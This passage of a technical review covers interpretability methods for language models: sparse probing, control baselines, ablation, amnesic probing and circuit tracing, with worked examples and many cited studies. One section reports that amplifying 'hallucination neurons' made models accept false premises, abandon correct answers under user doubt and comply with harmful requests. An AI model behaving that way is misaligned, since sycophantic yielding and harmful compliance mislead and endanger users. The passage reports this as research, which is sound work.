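Suppose a phrase shifts one of 2,048 neurons by five standard deviations and does not affect the others, and every neuron has independent noise of the same size. The best of 2,048 random mixtures of the neurons would typically shift by only about 0.4 standard deviations, because each mixture includes the noise of all the other neurons. If the phrase instead shifted the neurons along a random direction, the best neuron and the best mixture would shift by about the same amount.

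Individual neurons predicted the phrases better than the random mixtures did. Usually one to five neurons had a notably higher F1 than the rest, although all of the top 50 scored well. Probes with several units also generally had a lower loss on the original neurons than on the mixtures. This is good evidence that the neuron axes matter for these phrases, and supports the first section's argument that the nonlinearity makes those axes special. Gurnee and colleagues think the test probably understates the effect, because each negative example shares only one word with the phrase, which makes the task easy, and differences in context may also help the mixtures.

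The test doesn't show that the network has a neuron dedicated to each phrase, since polysemantic neurons such as those for "social security" would also have an advantage over random mixtures.

### Good rankings and good classifiers

Probing studies often rank units with one classifier and then use the same classifier to judge the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier, because a strong classifier can score well on badly chosen units.

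They used two classifiers from earlier work, the linear one of Dalvi and colleagues and the Gaussian one of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. They ran both on seven orderings of the same 768 units: the ranking from each classifier, a ranking by mean difference, the reverse of each of these three, and a random order. Their main model was multilingual BERT, and they covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

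In almost half of the combinations, the results were as one would hope. All three rankings beat the random order, and the random order beat all the reversed ones. In the others, the classifier could matter more than the ranking:

- In one group, the Gaussian classifier did better with random units, or even with the supposedly worst ones, than the linear classifier did with its own top choices.
- In another group, the linear classifier with random or reversed units beat the Gaussian classifier with its own top choices. The Gaussian classifier sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common value.

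Control tasks help explain the Gaussian classifier's successes. It was less selective than the linear classifier once it had enough units, which suggests that it was memorising words. Most of the part-of-speech combinations fell into the first group, and many parts of speech, such as pronouns, contain few enough words for a probe to memorise.

The rankings compared differently when each classifier used the other's ranking. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when there were few units, but better with its own when there were many. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than both.

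Gurnee and colleagues present optimal sparse probing as a solution to this problem, but its proof covers only one kind of linear classifier, and another classifier might still work better with other units. They also refit a logistic regression after every selection method, which is closer to what Antverg and Belinkov recommend.

### Changing the units that each ranking selects

Antverg and Belinkov also tested the rankings without any classifier. They took the top $k$ units in each ranking and shifted their activations from the average for one grammatical value, such as present tense, towards the average for another, such as past:

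$$h_j\leftarrow h_j+\alpha_j\left(\bar h_j^{\,\text{past}}-\bar h_j^{\,\text{present}}\right).$$

The factor $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the top unit and decreased to 0 for the bottom one. The rest of the model then predicted a word from the altered vector. The prediction counted as a success if it was a form of the same word with the property changed, as when "makes" became "made". Changing "makes" to "make" or "prepared" did not count.

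For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 units by mean difference produced the intended change in 37% of predictions. The total error rate was 49%, so some of the damage was unrelated to gender. (Setting the same 50 units to zero produced only 1% errors and no intended changes.)

Antverg and Belinkov give detailed results for English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender, each in three layers. The mean-difference ranking had the highest success rate in five of these nine cases and the linear ranking in the other four. The Gaussian ranking never came first, despite its strong probing results. Mean difference also needed the fewest units in every case, though it tied in one. In a second model, XLM-R, the linear and mean-difference rankings had the highest success rates.

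They conclude that the mean-difference ranking tends to select units that the model uses. Part of its advantage may come from the experiment's design, because the intervention moves each unit in proportion to its difference in means, the same quantity the ranking sorts by. A top unit with a difference of 2 moves by 16, while one with a difference of 0.1 moves by 0.8. The other rankings may include units that the model uses but that this intervention barely changes. The comparison between the linear and Gaussian rankings is less affected by this problem, and of those two, the ranking with better probing results did not produce better interventions.

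### Properties that the training task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that probes could read a property that never varied in the network's training data and so was useless for its task. They trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the original data.

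They then trained probes on separate sentences in which the property did vary. Always guessing the same answer would give 50%. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence:

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Varied, random word vectors | Constant, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
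| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless for the task lowered probe accuracy by less than one point in the first two columns. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which were pretrained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell sharply, but it stayed above 50% and was about the same whether or not the property varied.

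Ravichander and colleagues designed an artificial task in which the probed property was irrelevant. A network had to decide whether two strings, each starting with *a* or *b*, began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings, always after the first position, so it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect *c* well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but retained less information about *c*, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

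These probes were dense and had their own hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a single unit carries unneeded information. The words that indicated the property were different in the training and test sets, so memorisation doesn't explain the tense and number results. A small $k$ would therefore not fix the problem. If the word vectors already mark the past tense, a unit in a later layer may just carry that mark forward.

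Ravichander and colleagues add that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. This point applies less to sparse probes, because the information may be spread over more units than the probe can use.

### Networks with random weights

Probes can recover information even from networks with random weights, so such networks make a useful baseline. Hewitt and Liang used an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on it tagged 96.3% of words correctly, nearly as many as the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. But the probe on the untrained network also learned 75.7% of the random tags, compared with 65.2% for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words and more on what ELMo had learned about grammar.

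SAEs need the same baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance. A language model then wrote a description of each SAE feature and used it to judge which tokens activate the feature.

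In the largest model, these descriptions worked about equally well for the trained and random versions, but the gap was wider in small models. A further control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scored near chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or strengthen.

The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

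$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, counted over its most strongly activating examples. A feature that is active only on "the" has $H=0$, and one that is spread evenly over 16 tokens has $H=4$. In trained models, $H$ rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, it generally stayed low.

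Heap and colleagues did not train probes for chosen concepts in their main experiments, so their results bear only indirectly on sparse probing. Concepts that depend on one or a few tokens, such as month names, are the most likely to have a matching SAE feature in a random network. Finding such a feature with a probe in a trained network is therefore weak evidence of learning, unless the probe does clearly worse on the random version. This problem may be smaller outside language. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones, and they suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike words, are not necessarily rare in the data.

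### Data with planted features

Researchers can also generate artificial activations from a list of concepts they chose. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity, which is more information than researchers have about a real model.

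When all the planted features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A sparse probe for a rare concept might therefore find no good SAE feature even though the activations contain a clean direction for it.

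In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a broader one is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They paired each SAE feature with the planted feature closest to it in direction, and counted any non-zero activation of the SAE feature as a prediction that the planted feature was present.

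The best SAEs, which had the Matryoshka design, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar gap on real datasets. A lack of linear directions for the concepts cannot explain the gap here, since every planted feature has one.

The two scores are not strictly comparable. Logistic regression learned from labels, but nobody used labels to choose the SAE features or set their thresholds. A one-unit probe on the same SAE would use labels for both, so it might score above 0.88. The scores also average over different planted features. The logistic regression score covers the 4,096 most common, and the SAE score covers whichever ones its 4,096 features happened to match. The SAE is too small to have a separate feature for each of the 16,384 concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because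 they expect SAEs for real language models to also have fewer features than there are concepts.

The benchmark also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning good features. An SAE design called matching pursuit, which picks its active features one after another, reconstructed the activations best but had a poor F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the planted features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its F1 got worse. They think it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

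No later layer uses the activations in these datasets, so they can test whether a method finds a planted feature but not whether it finds units that a network uses. Testing the latter requires a network with a known mechanism. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention InterpBench, a 2024 set of partly artificial transformers for testing circuit-finding methods, but note that it doesn't apply directly to SAEs. A test of sparse probing on such a network would need to count the selected units outside the mechanism and the units in the mechanism that the probe misses. Probe accuracy alone would not reveal either error, as in the four-channel example.

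### What each control rules out

| Comparison | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels for each word | The probe can memorise almost any labelling | The unit may respond to something correlated with the concept |
| Random mixtures of neurons | Any direction in the layer would do equally well | The neuron may also respond to unrelated concepts |
| A different classifier on the same units | The units suit only the classifier that chose them | Both classifiers may rely on the same shortcut in the data |
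| A network trained with the property held constant | The property would be equally readable if the task had no use for it | The network may use other units for the property |
| A network with random weights | The input and architecture explain the whole score | Training may have produced a unit that later layers ignore |
| Planted features | The method fails even when clean directions exist | Real activations may have a different structure |

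A good result in the fourth row would be a clear drop in probe accuracy when the property is constant. Ravichander and colleagues did not find such a drop.

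## How ablation evidence differs from probe evidence

A unit can pass every control in the previous section and still have no effect on the network's output. Ablation tests for that effect, and it can also reveal units that affect the output without predicting the concept.

### What replaces the activation

Researchers mostly choose among three replacements for a unit's activation:

- Zero ablation sets the unit to 0.
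- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference dataset.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on another input, chosen at random.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages activations over 20,000 samples for mean ablation, separately for each token position. It also uses optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with an optimised constant.

Let $S$ be the set of ablated units, $r$ their replacement values, $f(x)$ the network's prediction for input $x$, $y$ the correct output and $L$ the network's own loss. The ablation effect is

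$$\Delta(S)=\mathbb E\big[L\big(f(x;\,a_S\leftarrow r),\,y\big)\big]-\mathbb E\big[L\big(f(x),\,y\big)\big].$$

A probe on the same units minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\log\!\big(1+e^{-z(w^\top a_S+b)}\big)\Big]$$

over $w$ and $b$. The concept label $z$ appears only in the probe's objective, and the network's output appears only in the ablation effect. Someone could delete every layer after the probed one and the probe's score would not change. The concept enters an ablation only through the choice of inputs, for example when a researcher compares $\Delta$ on French text with $\Delta$ on other text.

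### Four channels with an output

Suppose the four channels from the section on selection belong to a network whose output is the sign of $(C+D)/2$. Because $D$ is a copy of $C$, the output is the sign of $C$, which matches the label 84.1% of the time.

| Channels set to zero | Best probe on those channels | Network's accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 100% | 84.1% |
| $A$ and $C$ | 92.1% | 84.1% |
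| $C$ | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $D$ | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $C$ and $D$ | 84.1% | 50% |

Ablating $\{A,B\}$, the best pair for a probe, has no effect, because the output never depends on either channel. The network uses $C$, but zeroing it leaves $D/2$, which has the same sign. The output becomes the same for every input only when both $C$ and $D$ are zero, and accuracy then falls to 50%. Someone who ablated the channels one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

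Mean ablation gives the same results as zeroing because every channel averages zero. Resample ablation gives different results because it replaces $C$ with a value $C'$ from another input, which often inserts wrong information, whereas zeroing only removes information. The other input has the same label half the time, and then $C'+D$ has the right sign with probability $\Phi(\sqrt2)=0.921$. When the labels differ, their contributions to $C'$ and $D$ cancel, and the sign is right half the time. Accuracy therefore falls to $(0.921+0.5)/2\approx71.1\%$, so resampling $C$ alone is enough to detect it.

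The result of an ablation also depends on how damage is measured. Zeroing $C$ halves $(C+D)/2$, so a loss that depended on the size of the output as well as its sign would change.

Ablating every pair would also expose $C$ and $D$, but a layer of 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs. Probing can narrow the search. Once a probe has selected $C$, a check for strongly correlated units finds $D$, and the two can be ablated together.

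### One French neuron in a small model and a large one

When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the French neuron of the 70-million-parameter model at zero, the model's loss on French text rose by 8%. Doing the same to a neuron in their 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss by only 0.2%. The damage was largely confined to the relevant context, which is good evidence that these neurons do something specific.

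The large model has over 40 times as many neurons, so a single neuron probably matters less in it. But the average can hide a strong effect on a few tokens. If a neuron mattered for only one French token in fifty and raised the loss there by 10%, the average rise would also be 0.2% (assuming similar losses on all tokens). Such a concentrated effect is plausible for neurons that partly serve to distinguish different uses of the same token.

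The neurons for facts about people gave a negative result. Gurnee and colleagues prompted the models with a few examples and asked them to classify people by gender, by occupation and by whether they were alive. Ablating individual neurons that predicted these facts had very limited effect. They offer two explanations:

- The network has already computed the fact elsewhere, and the neuron merely responds to it.
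- Other neurons carry the same information, so losing one makes little difference.

In the four-channel example, the neuron would resemble $A$ under the first explanation and $C$ under the second. Ablating progressively larger groups of the selected neurons could help distinguish the two explanations. If there are backups, accuracy should eventually fall further than it does after ablating equally large groups of random neurons. If the neurons only respond to the fact, ablating the whole group should have little effect on accuracy.

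The neurons may also matter for a different output. A neuron for gender might help the model choose between "he" and "she" in ordinary text without affecting its answers to a classification prompt. A small $\Delta$ shows only that the ablation had little effect on the loss the researcher chose.

### Removing a property from the whole layer

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, avoided the problem of backups within a layer by removing a property from the layer's activations altogether:

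1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe reads from every activation vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered vectors and measure its accuracy.

For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the removal is

$$h\leftarrow h-(w^\top h)\,w.$$

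If $w$ is non-zero only at unit $j$, projecting out $w$ is the same as zero ablation of unit $j$. Amnesic probing therefore extends zero ablation to directions that combine many units.

In the four-channel example, removing one direction is enough to erase the label. The difference between the class means is proportional to $(1,0,1,1)$, and projecting it out turns both $C$ and $D$ into $(m-n)/3$. The network's accuracy then falls to 50%. The test correctly shows that the network uses information about $z$, which ablating single channels did not. But it doesn't show which channels matter, because the projection also removes the label from $A$.

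Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, just before the layer that predicts words. In the version below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and its accuracy with nothing removed was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
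| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can detect phrase boundaries well, but removing this information from the model did not reduce its accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model might process the information in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so the model may use them slightly in that setting.

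Across six properties (the sixth was each word's syntactic dependency), they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the property.

The method also includes a control to check whether it removed too much. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct value of the property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final layer. If the model had lost only that property, accuracy should recover. Accuracy did recover for most properties, but for syntactic dependencies it reached only 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed other useful information.

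### How much of the damage was specific

Removing the fine part-of-speech categories took 585 directions out of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing 585 random directions was enough to reduce word prediction accuracy to 56.5%. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared the original procedure with two that remove fewer directions.

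Mean projection removes one direction per category, the difference between the category's mean activation and the mean of everything else. This direction is the signed version of the mean-difference score, taken over all units at once. LEACE is more elaborate and provably removes all linearly readable information about the property.

For the fine part-of-speech categories, word prediction changed as follows:

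| Removal method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In this repetition, the original procedure did less damage than random removal for both parts of speech and syntactic dependencies, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses either property. With the other methods, removing the property did clearly more damage than removing random directions, which still supports the conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech. But the apparent damage from removing them fell from about 80 points to between 23 and 29.

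Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke down the damage by word type. Mean projection mainly affected determiners, conjunctions and pronouns, and did not affect verbs, whereas the original procedure reduced accuracy on verbs by 9.6 points. However, a few extreme activations can shift a category's mean and cause mean projection to remove the wrong direction.

### Predictive, causal, both or neither

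These results provide real examples for most of the possible combinations:

| | Ablation changes the output | Ablation has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the concept** | The French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model | Single neurons for people's gender or occupation |
| **Does not predict the concept** | SAE features that rebuild massive activations | The French neuron, as a candidate for German |

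A probe cannot find the units in the lower left cell. The SAE features that reconstruct massive activations are one example, and they dominated Delisle and Tan's ranking by ablation effect. A probe cannot use an activation that is nearly the same in every text to identify French texts, but later layers may still depend on that activation. Suppressor units can also belong in this cell. If the output of the four-channel network were the sign of $A-B$, zeroing $B$ would lower accuracy from 100% to 84.1%, even though $B$ alone carries no information about the label.

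When the concept is German, the French neuron belongs in the lower right cell. It is inactive on German and most other languages, and ablating it barely changes the loss on German text. A unit's cell therefore depends on the concept and output chosen.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

The best-known recent study to combine sparse selection with intervention is Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They looked for neurons that predict when a language model will hallucinate, meaning that it gives a plausible but false answer. For each of six models, the procedure was:

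1. Ask the model each question from a trivia dataset, TriviaQA, ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers incorrectly.
2. Mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".
3. Measure each neuron's contribution to its layer's output at each token. This is the length of the vector that the neuron adds, divided by the length of the layer's whole output.
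4. Train a logistic probe with an $L_1$ penalty to separate false answer tokens from true answer tokens and from all the other tokens.
5. Keep the neurons with positive weights.

The procedure kept fewer than 1 neuron in 1,000, and in two of the three larger models only about 1 in 100,000. On new TriviaQA answers, probes on the selected neurons were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. The probes on the selected neurons also worked on biomedical questions. For questions about things that do not exist, their accuracy was above 70% in five models but only 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, below the 51% for random neurons.

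Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 (zero ablation) and 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed misleading context, gave up a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, or complied with harmful requests. All four generally became more frequent as $\alpha$ rose. The average increase per unit of $\alpha$ was about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 7 to 9 points over the whole range. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it.

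The interventions are good evidence that the neurons can influence these behaviours, but one reason for caution is that compliance did not always rise steadily with $\alpha$. Gemma 3 4B gave in to the user's doubts more often at first, then less often as $\alpha$ increased further. Gao and colleagues think strong amplification may push activations outside their normal range.

They also chose the strength of the $L_1$ penalty to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. Ablation results therefore affected which neurons counted as hallucination neurons, and good TriviaQA performance under suppression is partly a result of that choice.

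Finally, they infer from a neuron's positive weight that its activation correlates positively with hallucination. Haufe and colleagues showed that this inference fails when a classifier uses many units at once, because a suppressor, a unit that only helps cancel noise in other units, can have a large weight of either sign. Comparing each neuron's average contribution on true and false answers would show whether the correlation is positive.

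### Follow-up tests on the same kind of neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it, and then ablated the selected neurons. The figures are shares of correct answers:

| Model and questions | Neurons | Unchanged | Set to zero | Doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 9 | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
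| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 7 | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The drops of 2.4 and 0.9 points from zeroing the neurons are statistically significant, but they seem to be weaker evidence of a causal effect than the confirmation the paper takes them to be, because the significance test compares zeroing with no intervention rather than with random neurons. The random figure also appears to refer to zeroing, and if so, random neurons account for 1.4 of the 2.4 points on trivia. In MedGemma, doubling the neurons reduced accuracy more than removing them did, which could mean that any disturbance is harmful.

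Even a real drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret. A model that guessed less often would score lower because refusals count as wrong answers, and a model with general damage would also score lower. The paper did not test the models' other abilities after the intervention and names such tests as the most important next step.

The effects could also be small because other neurons act as backups for the zeroed ones. Of 22 selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with an unselected neuron. Zeroing one of those 19 may be like zeroing $C$ and leaving $D$ in place. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave only moderately similar sets. On average, two sets shared 45% to 69% of their combined neurons. An $L_2$ penalty produced a very different ranking, whose top neurons included at most a quarter of the original selection. The paper proposes ablating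 the correlated neurons too, but leaves this for future work.

Findings also differ on how general the neurons are. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained the same kind of probe in six domains and tested each one in all the others. Across five models, the average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and only 0.563 between domains. Part of the drop may reflect how different the tasks are, since the domains include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code, where a "hallucination" is simply a wrong answer. Transfer can be much better between sets of factual questions. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, a probe trained on trivia had an AUC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, although one trained on biomedical questions had an AUC of only 0.626 on trivia.

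### Removing SAE features and checking the probes

Ablation can also test whether a set of SAE features is specific to one concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced targeted probe perturbation for this purpose. A researcher trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, then ablates the features associated with one class and checks which probes lose accuracy.

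Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablation of the features for class $i$. With $m$ classes, the score is

$$\frac1m\sum_i\big(A_i-A_{i,i}\big)-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(A_j-A_{i,j}\big).$$

Suppose ablating the features for nurses lowers the nurse probe's accuracy from 95% to 60% and the other probes' accuracy from 95% to 93% on average. Nurses then contribute $35-2=33$ points. If the ablation lowered every probe's accuracy equally, nurses would contribute nothing, however large the drop.

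Ablating a feature and measuring the effect on probes can reveal two problems that sparse probing misses. A feature may identify nurses well but be only one of many that carry the information, in which case ablating it would hardly affect a probe that can use the others. A feature may also respond to both nurses and doctors, in which case ablating it would damage the probes for both professions.

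The units that work best for reading a concept are not necessarily the best for removing it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds its units from raw coordinates of Gemma 3 4B without training an SAE. In sparse probing, a merged set of 16,000 concepts matched the SAE, while the full catalogue of over 400,000 did slightly worse when the probe used 5 to 20 units. In targeted ablation, the full catalogue removed concepts as cleanly as the SAE, but only when enough units were ablated together.

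Targeted probe perturbation intervenes on activations, but its score doesn't involve the language model's predictions. The score shows which features carry the information the probes use. Determining whether the language model uses those features still requires measuring the model's output.

### Limits of ablation

Ablation may set an activation to a value that the network never produces. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as more aggressive than mean ablation because every component writes to a shared residual stream. Zeroing an irrelevant component can therefore disrupt later components that matter. In the paper's experiments, a reduced model needed more components to keep its performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

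Mean ablation is not always safe either. The earlier neuron, which is near 0 on French text and at $+1$ or $-1$ on everything else, has a mean of 0 if $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common. Both zero and mean ablation would then set the neuron to its French value on every text, which inserts a false signal instead of removing a true one. Resample ablation uses only values the unit actually takes, though their combination with the other activations may still be unnatural.

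Later layers can also compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied how Chinchilla 7B, a language model, recalls facts. Knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its contribution, whereas in the case of $C$ and $D$ the backup was already active and did not change. Chinchilla 7B compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suspected that dropout causes compensation.

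*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much the rest of a model compensates for an ablated component. It compares the component's direct contribution to the correct next token's score with the fall in that score after ablation. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3. The score can also fall by more than 0.5 if later components work less well on the altered activations. Ablation can therefore understate or overstate what a unit does in the intact network.

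Ablating a polysemantic neuron, such as one that responds to both French and chess commentary, damages the model's performance on both. The rise in loss on French shows that the model uses the neuron for French, but not that the neuron is specific to French. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines ideal removal of a concept as changing the model's answer on every example of that concept and on no others. It proposes suppressing a neuron strongly only when its activation lies in a range that is distinctive of the concept, and more gently when other concepts produce the same values, whereas setting the neuron to zero suppresses it fully in both cases.

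### Which method to use first

Probing takes much less computation than ablation when there are many candidate units. One run over the data records the activations of every neuron, and the mean-difference scores can then be computed almost immediately. Ablation requires a new run for every unit or group of units. Ablating each of the 524,288 neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' largest model separately on 1,000 texts would mean running the model on a text 524 million times. At 100 texts per second, that would take about two months, compared with ten seconds to record the activations for a probe. Testing ten selected neurons by ablation would take under two minutes.

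This favours probing first when the concept is clear and its location is unknown. Probing requires a labelled dataset, which researchers can often reuse for other models. Ablation is a better starting point when the behaviour is clear but the concepts behind it are unknown. Ablating each layer of a 32-layer model in turn takes only 32 runs over the data, and the layers whose ablation changes the behaviour are then good places to probe.

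A failed probe is not always a reason to stop investigating, because a linear probe can miss information that is present in the network, and a sparse probe can miss more. This limitation weakens Elazar and colleagues' argument that the network cannot be using a property if a probe for it does no better than chance.

After probing, the most useful ablations compare four sets of units: each selected unit alone, all the selected units together, the selected units with their closest correlates, and an equal number of random units from the same layer. Ablating each set on text with and without the concept helps separate specific effects from general damage. If only the set with the correlates has a specific effect, the probe found part of a redundant group. If no set has one, the units may carry information about the concept without contributing to the measured output, or later layers may be compensating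 for their loss.

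## From selected neurons to a circuit in a language model

Ablation can show that a network uses a neuron, but not what activates the neuron or what later layers do with it. A circuit analysis tries to find out both, and a probe can supply its starting point:

1. Choose a concept. Collect examples with and without it that are otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Train sparse probes on every layer for several values of $k$, and keep the neurons from small probes with high held-out scores.
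3. Record the activations of those neurons on a large sample of ordinary text to see what else activates them.
4. Ablate the neurons and measure the loss on text with and without the concept.
5. Trace backwards to the earlier parts of the network that activate them.
6. Trace forwards to what they change, both in the output and in later layers.
7. Test the resulting set of units and connections as a circuit.

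Steps 1 to 4 reduce thousands of candidates to a few neurons, which helps because tracing connections takes much more work than scoring units.

### Tracing what activates a neuron

A neuron's input is a sum that researchers can take apart. Neuron $j$ computes $a_j=\sigma(w_j\cdot\gamma(h)+b_j)$, where $w_j$ is its row of $W_{\text{in}}$. If $o_c$ is the part of the residual stream $h$ that component $c$ added, and $\gamma$ simply divides the stream by a number $s$, then

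$$w_j\cdot\gamma(h)=\frac1s\sum_c w_j\cdot o_c.$$

Each term is one component's contribution to the neuron on that input. A component with a large positive term helps activate the neuron. To explain why the component wrote that output, a researcher has to repeat the process one step further back.

Attention layers complicate this because they mix information from many tokens, in proportions that depend on the text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) simplifies the problem for the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Some heads spread their attention broadly and with little regard to content, so the constant that normalises their attention stays close to its average. The paper estimates that constant from a sample text, which reduces several heads to a linear summary of the surrounding text.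 The model's weights can then be used to find neurons that respond to this summary. One neuron found this way, without a labelled dataset, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

Interventions can also trace connections between components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their method, path patching, tests whether one attention head directly affects a later component. They run the model on the sentence but replace the head's output, only along the direct route to the later component, with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" drops, the connection matters. They worked backwards from the model's output and found a circuit of 26 heads.

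### Reading a neuron's output weights

When neuron $j$ is active, it adds $a_j u_j$ to the residual stream, where $u_j$ is its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. At the end of the network, a matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each possible next token. Ignoring the final normaliser, the neuron's direct effect on the logit of token $v$ is

$$a_j\,(W_U u_j)_v.$$

The vector $W_U u_j$ depends only on the weights, so computing it takes no text at all.

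The end-of-sentence neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' study show how this can refine a label. They raise most capitalised tokens, but words such as "Finally" and "However" gain the most, while chemical elements, proper nouns and names in CamelCase (a style common in code) lose the most. So the neurons seem to promote words that typically open a sentence, and "raises capitals" is too broad a description. A probe for the ends of sentences could find these neurons but could not show which words they promote, because its labels describe only the input.

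A neuron's output weights show only its direct effect on the model's output. A neuron in an early layer may act mainly through later layers, in which case the tokens whose scores it directly raises most can be a poor guide to its role.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the whole network and $G$ a proposed circuit, and let $F(G)$ be the score on the task when everything outside $G$ is ablated. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit:

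- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the whole network, so $|F(M)-F(G)|$ is small.
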